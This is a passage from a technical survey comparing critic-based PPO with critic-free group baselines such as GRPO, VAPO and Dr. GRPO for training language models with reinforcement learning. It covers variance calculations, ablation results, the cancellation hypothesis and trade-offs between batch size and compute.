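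A rough calculation shows how accurate a critic must be. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, $\lambda = 1$, and the outcome becomes clear at a steady rate along the response, the remaining variance in the outcome falls from 0.25 at the prompt to 0 at the end, averaging 0.125. The mean squared credit is this variance plus the critic's squared error. If the noise in the policy gradient is proportional to the mean squared credit, halving the latter reduces the noise as much as doubling the batch.

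| Typical critic error | Mean squared credit | Responses that groups of 16 need for each response with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.165 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.215 | 1.2 |

The critics measured in earlier sections had typical errors of around 0.2. By this estimate, the benefit of such a critic roughly matches its extra memory and compute on mathematics and exceeds them on agent tasks. The estimate leaves out the benefit of more prompts per batch and the further noise reduction (and bias) from a $\lambda$ below 1. It is less favourable to the critic on prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, because the group mean is already accurate there.

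### Why many developers dropped the critic

Li and colleagues write that the field moved to critic-free training because critics took too much memory and compute, and their estimates seemed too unreliable to justify it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) returned to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, for training on human feedback. It was one of a group of papers that computed the baseline from several responses to a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 then showed that GRPO could train a strong reasoning model, and later models from Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax were also trained without a critic. Researchers adopted GRPO for smaller open models too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) follows DeepSeek's recipe on a range of base models and cites the efficiency of training without a separate value model.

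This history is evidence that critic-free training works and is convenient. It is weaker evidence that critics don't help, since critics did better in some early comparisons. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes the Logic-RL project, in which PPO with $\lambda = 1$ clearly beat GRPO on accuracy and reward.

Open-Reasoner-Zero is the best-known early recipe that kept the critic. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with ordinary PPO, a right-or-wrong reward and $\lambda = 1$. At each step they sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, then updated the policy once and the critic twelve times. They report that the 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, which started from the same base, on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA, in a tenth of the training steps.

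*VAPO* gives a less favourable account, reporting that Open-Reasoner-Zero only matched critic-free methods such as GRPO and DAPO. It cites no scores for this, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of critic-free baseline, since DAPO scored three points higher than DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024.

Neither account isolates the critic's effect. Hu and colleagues also used their own set of 129,000 problems and dropped DeepSeek's reward for correct formatting. A tenth of the steps means a tenth of the compute only if the steps are the same size. With 64 responses per prompt, the group mean estimates a prompt's value to within about 0.06, so at $\lambda = 1$ the critic could improve on it only by estimating how the value changes within a response.

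### VAPO's seven changes

VAPO, from ByteDance, provides stronger evidence for critics. It makes seven changes to PPO, and its ablations remove each one separately. On AIME 2024, the full method scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, and 5 for ordinary PPO. All the models started from Qwen2.5 32B, and all scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Change to PPO | What it does | Score without it |
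|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy changes | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | Trains the critic on the observed reward | 33 |
| Length-adaptive GAE | Sets the policy's $\lambda$ from the response length, with $\alpha = 0.05$ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets a token's probability ratio rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Weights all tokens in a batch equally, so long responses count for more | 53 |
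| Imitation loss | Also raises the probability of every correct response, with a weight of 0.1 | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55 |

The drops add up to 123 points, although the seven changes together gained only 55. Each drop therefore measures how much one change matters when the other six are present. Pretraining, for example, would matter far less in a recipe with $\lambda$ at or near 1.

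Only the first three rows concern the critic. The clipping limit and token-level loss came from DAPO, and group sampling came from GRPO. The ablations show that a recipe that relies heavily on a critic needs a good one. They don't show that a good critic beats a group mean, because no run replaces only the critic with a group mean. Such a run wouldn't require generating any additional text, since VAPO already samples 16 responses to each prompt.

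The 10-point lead over DAPO therefore combines the critic's effect with other differences. Without the imitation loss, the lead is 4 points, or about one of the 30 problems. The imitation loss also interacts with the critic, which the ablation can't show. On fresh samples, raising the probability of correct responses pushes the policy in the same average direction as a policy gradient that uses the observed right-or-wrong reward and no baseline. Length-adaptive GAE at $\alpha = 0.05$ gives that reward almost no weight on early tokens, and the imitation loss restores some of that weight, so part of the 6-point gain from the imitation loss may come from compensating for heavy reliance on the critic.

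VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% of DAPO's update steps. If both used the same number of responses per step, a critic that multiplied compute by 1.6 would cancel nearly all of that saving, before counting the 50 steps of pretraining. The last row of the table is stronger evidence for the critic, because VAPO scored 55 with one response per prompt, where no group baseline is possible.

### Critics and group baselines with equal numbers of responses

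Qi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between BPCO, their critic recipe, and a group baseline, Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO sampled one response to each of 16 times as many prompts, so both used the same number of responses. Both also used DPPO's clipping.

| Task | Policy | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO |
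|---|---|---|
| 40,300 mathematics problems | 1.5 billion parameters | Better in training and on AIME 2025 |
| 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Better on AIME 2025 |
| 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | About equal |
| Open-ended prompts graded by a rubric | 4 billion parameters | Faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the number of responses does not account for the critic's memory and compute. Dr. GRPO therefore needed fewer resources for the same result where the two methods tied. The cases where BPCO won still need a comparison with a Dr. GRPO run that uses the equivalent of the critic's compute to generate extra text.

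The comparison also changes two things at once, because BPCO both uses a critic and trains on more prompts per batch. Under the covariance formula in the POISE paper, sampling one response per prompt instead of 16 reduces the noise from differences between prompts to a sixteenth. This is a benefit of using a critic, but it is unrelated to token-level credit. A group baseline with two or four responses per prompt would capture much of it, and testing one would show how much of BPCO's lead depends on the critic.

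A poor critic can use this extra memory and compute and still do worse than training without a critic. In the same experiments, the weaker critic recipe, which lacked BPCO's bounded output and raw advantages, finished slightly below the critic-free Dr. GRPO on the rubric task.

### Token credit without a critic

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* challenges the view that group methods can't tell tokens apart. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but the policy's parameters connect the tokens, so an update for one token also changes the probability of others. To first order, one update changes the log-probability of token $j$ by

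$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ the credit of token $k$, and $g_k$ the gradient of its log-probability. The first term is the token's own credit. The sum is the influence of all other tokens.

For most pairs of tokens this influence is close to zero. If we consider only the policy's output layer, it is large when the two positions contain the same token and have similar internal representations, and the policy was uncertain at both. If the policy gave the shared token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the influence is proportional to (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. If both probabilities were 0.99, it is proportional to 0.0001.

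Suppose the policy answers a prompt four times and succeeds twice, so the credits are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If similar occurrences of a phrase influence each other equally, the net push on it is the sum of the credits of the responses that contain it:

| Phrase | Successes that contain it | Failures that contain it | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard opening | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Check of an intermediate result | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
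| Unjustified assumption | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |

The opening's credits cancel. The check gains probability even in the failed response, where its credit was negative. The same effect appeared in actual GRPO updates, where nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction from their credit, and successful and failed responses had similar shares of tokens that gained probability. The effect largely disappeared when training used only successful responses.

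Sampling continuations with and without each token gave an estimate of the token's value. Tokens that gained probability had higher estimated values than tokens that lost it, in both successful and failed responses, but the gap was only a few thousandths of the reward. The gap widened when the batch increased from 16 to 96 or the responses per prompt from one to eight.

The hypothesis explains how the averaging behind group credit can happen inside the policy's parameters, but this averaging doesn't use information that a critic lacks. At $\lambda = 1$, a critic also gives positive credit to successes and negative credit to failures, provided its predictions stay within the reward range, so credit for phrases shared by successes and failures cancels there too. The critic's role is to reduce the noise that remains. The dependence on sample size also suggests that implicit credit is weakest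 when responses are scarce, which is when a critic should help most.

Two changes that add little compute can improve GRPO. One keeps all responses to a prompt in the same minibatch, because many training systems split them up at random. The other waits until a batch contains enough successes and failures, which discards some responses. Together, they raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.1 to 50.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 31.9 to 36.1 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 37.8 to 45.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed. These gains are as large as many reported advantages of critics over GRPO, so a comparison may overrate the critic if its GRPO implementation splits up responses to the same prompt.

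In another test, putting successes and failures in separate minibatches hurt performance badly. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen simply because the group mean no longer works as a baseline within an update when the minibatch contains only positive credits.

### Evidence from simulated control

Outside language models, removing the critic has often failed. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several other critic-free baselines on five standard control tasks, with ten random seeds each. PPO did substantially better on all but CartPole, a short pole-balancing task where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. On HalfCheetah, none of the critic-free methods learned without discounting later rewards.

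De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that a critic is still necessary on long tasks. The experiment supports this for those tasks, but several differences make it weak evidence about language models. Their groups contained episodes with different starting states, so the group mean was a worse baseline than the mean over responses to a single prompt. This may be why groups of 8 did better than larger ones. PPO also updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while GRPO updated only after complete episodes. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, PPO therefore collected about eight times as many batches from the same million steps. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that critic-free methods work for language models because the policy is already capable and the reward arrives only at the end.

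Wei and colleagues removed most of these differences. Their control tasks gave one reward at the end, each GRPO group shared a starting state, and PPO and GRPO made the same number of updates with equal batches. They describe an estimate of the policy gradient with two numbers. Alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the estimate's average direction and the true gradient, so bias lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its mean. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

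$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a critic that bootstraps has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 400$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. At 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.40 for the critic and 0.22 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 6,400 responses, and at 10,000 the critic's is 0.88 and GRPO's is 0.91. More samples remove noise but not bias, so if the critic lowers alignment, GRPO has the higher cosine once there are enough responses.

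On HalfCheetah, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. With 200-step episodes, PPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1.5 still led at 65,536 episodes per update. Wei and colleagues tested the formula only on control tasks, though their language model results follow the same pattern.

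### Batch size, response length and the cost of a response

For language models, Wei and colleagues varied the number of responses per update and found that the critic's advantage disappeared in larger batches:

| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 responses | GRPO level or ahead at 1,024 and 4,096 |
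| Command-line agents, up to 65,536 tokens | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 | All methods within 0.6 points at 2,048 |

For short mathematics responses, the result favours GRPO. Few developers train on only 16 responses per update, and with 1,024 the critic added compute without raising the score. The critics had seen reference answers and solutions, so critics without that information would probably do no better.

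On long agent tasks, the critic saved compute at batch sizes that developers use. PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against GRPO's 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. Reusing the pretrained critic in several runs would reduce the pretraining compute per run.

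This saving is uncertain for two reasons. The agent comparison has one training run per setting, and its error bars cover only repeated evaluations. Every run also made 200 updates regardless of batch size, so GRPO with 128 responses might have caught up if the compute saved by having no critic had gone to more updates. The comparison therefore shows that a critic helps when the number of updates is fixed, but not how best to use a fixed amount of compute.

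The cost of a response matters as much as its length. If each attempt needs a sandbox, paid tool calls or a language model as judge, the critic accounts for a smaller share of the total cost, and needing fewer responses saves more. When responses are cheap and short, the critic's share grows and the savings shrink. At large compute budgets, GRPO matched PPO on the command-line tasks with 18% to 29% less compute.

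The number of responses per prompt can settle whether to use a critic without a cost calculation. When a recipe already samples 16 or 64 responses to each prompt, the group mean takes almost no extra compute, and a critic has to improve on an accurate baseline. When tasks appear only once, attempts start from different summaries after compaction, or an asynchronous system can't wait for a whole group, developers have no good group mean. They then have to choose between a critic and a cruder baseline, such as the running average of recent rewards, which did poorly in the SAO experiments.
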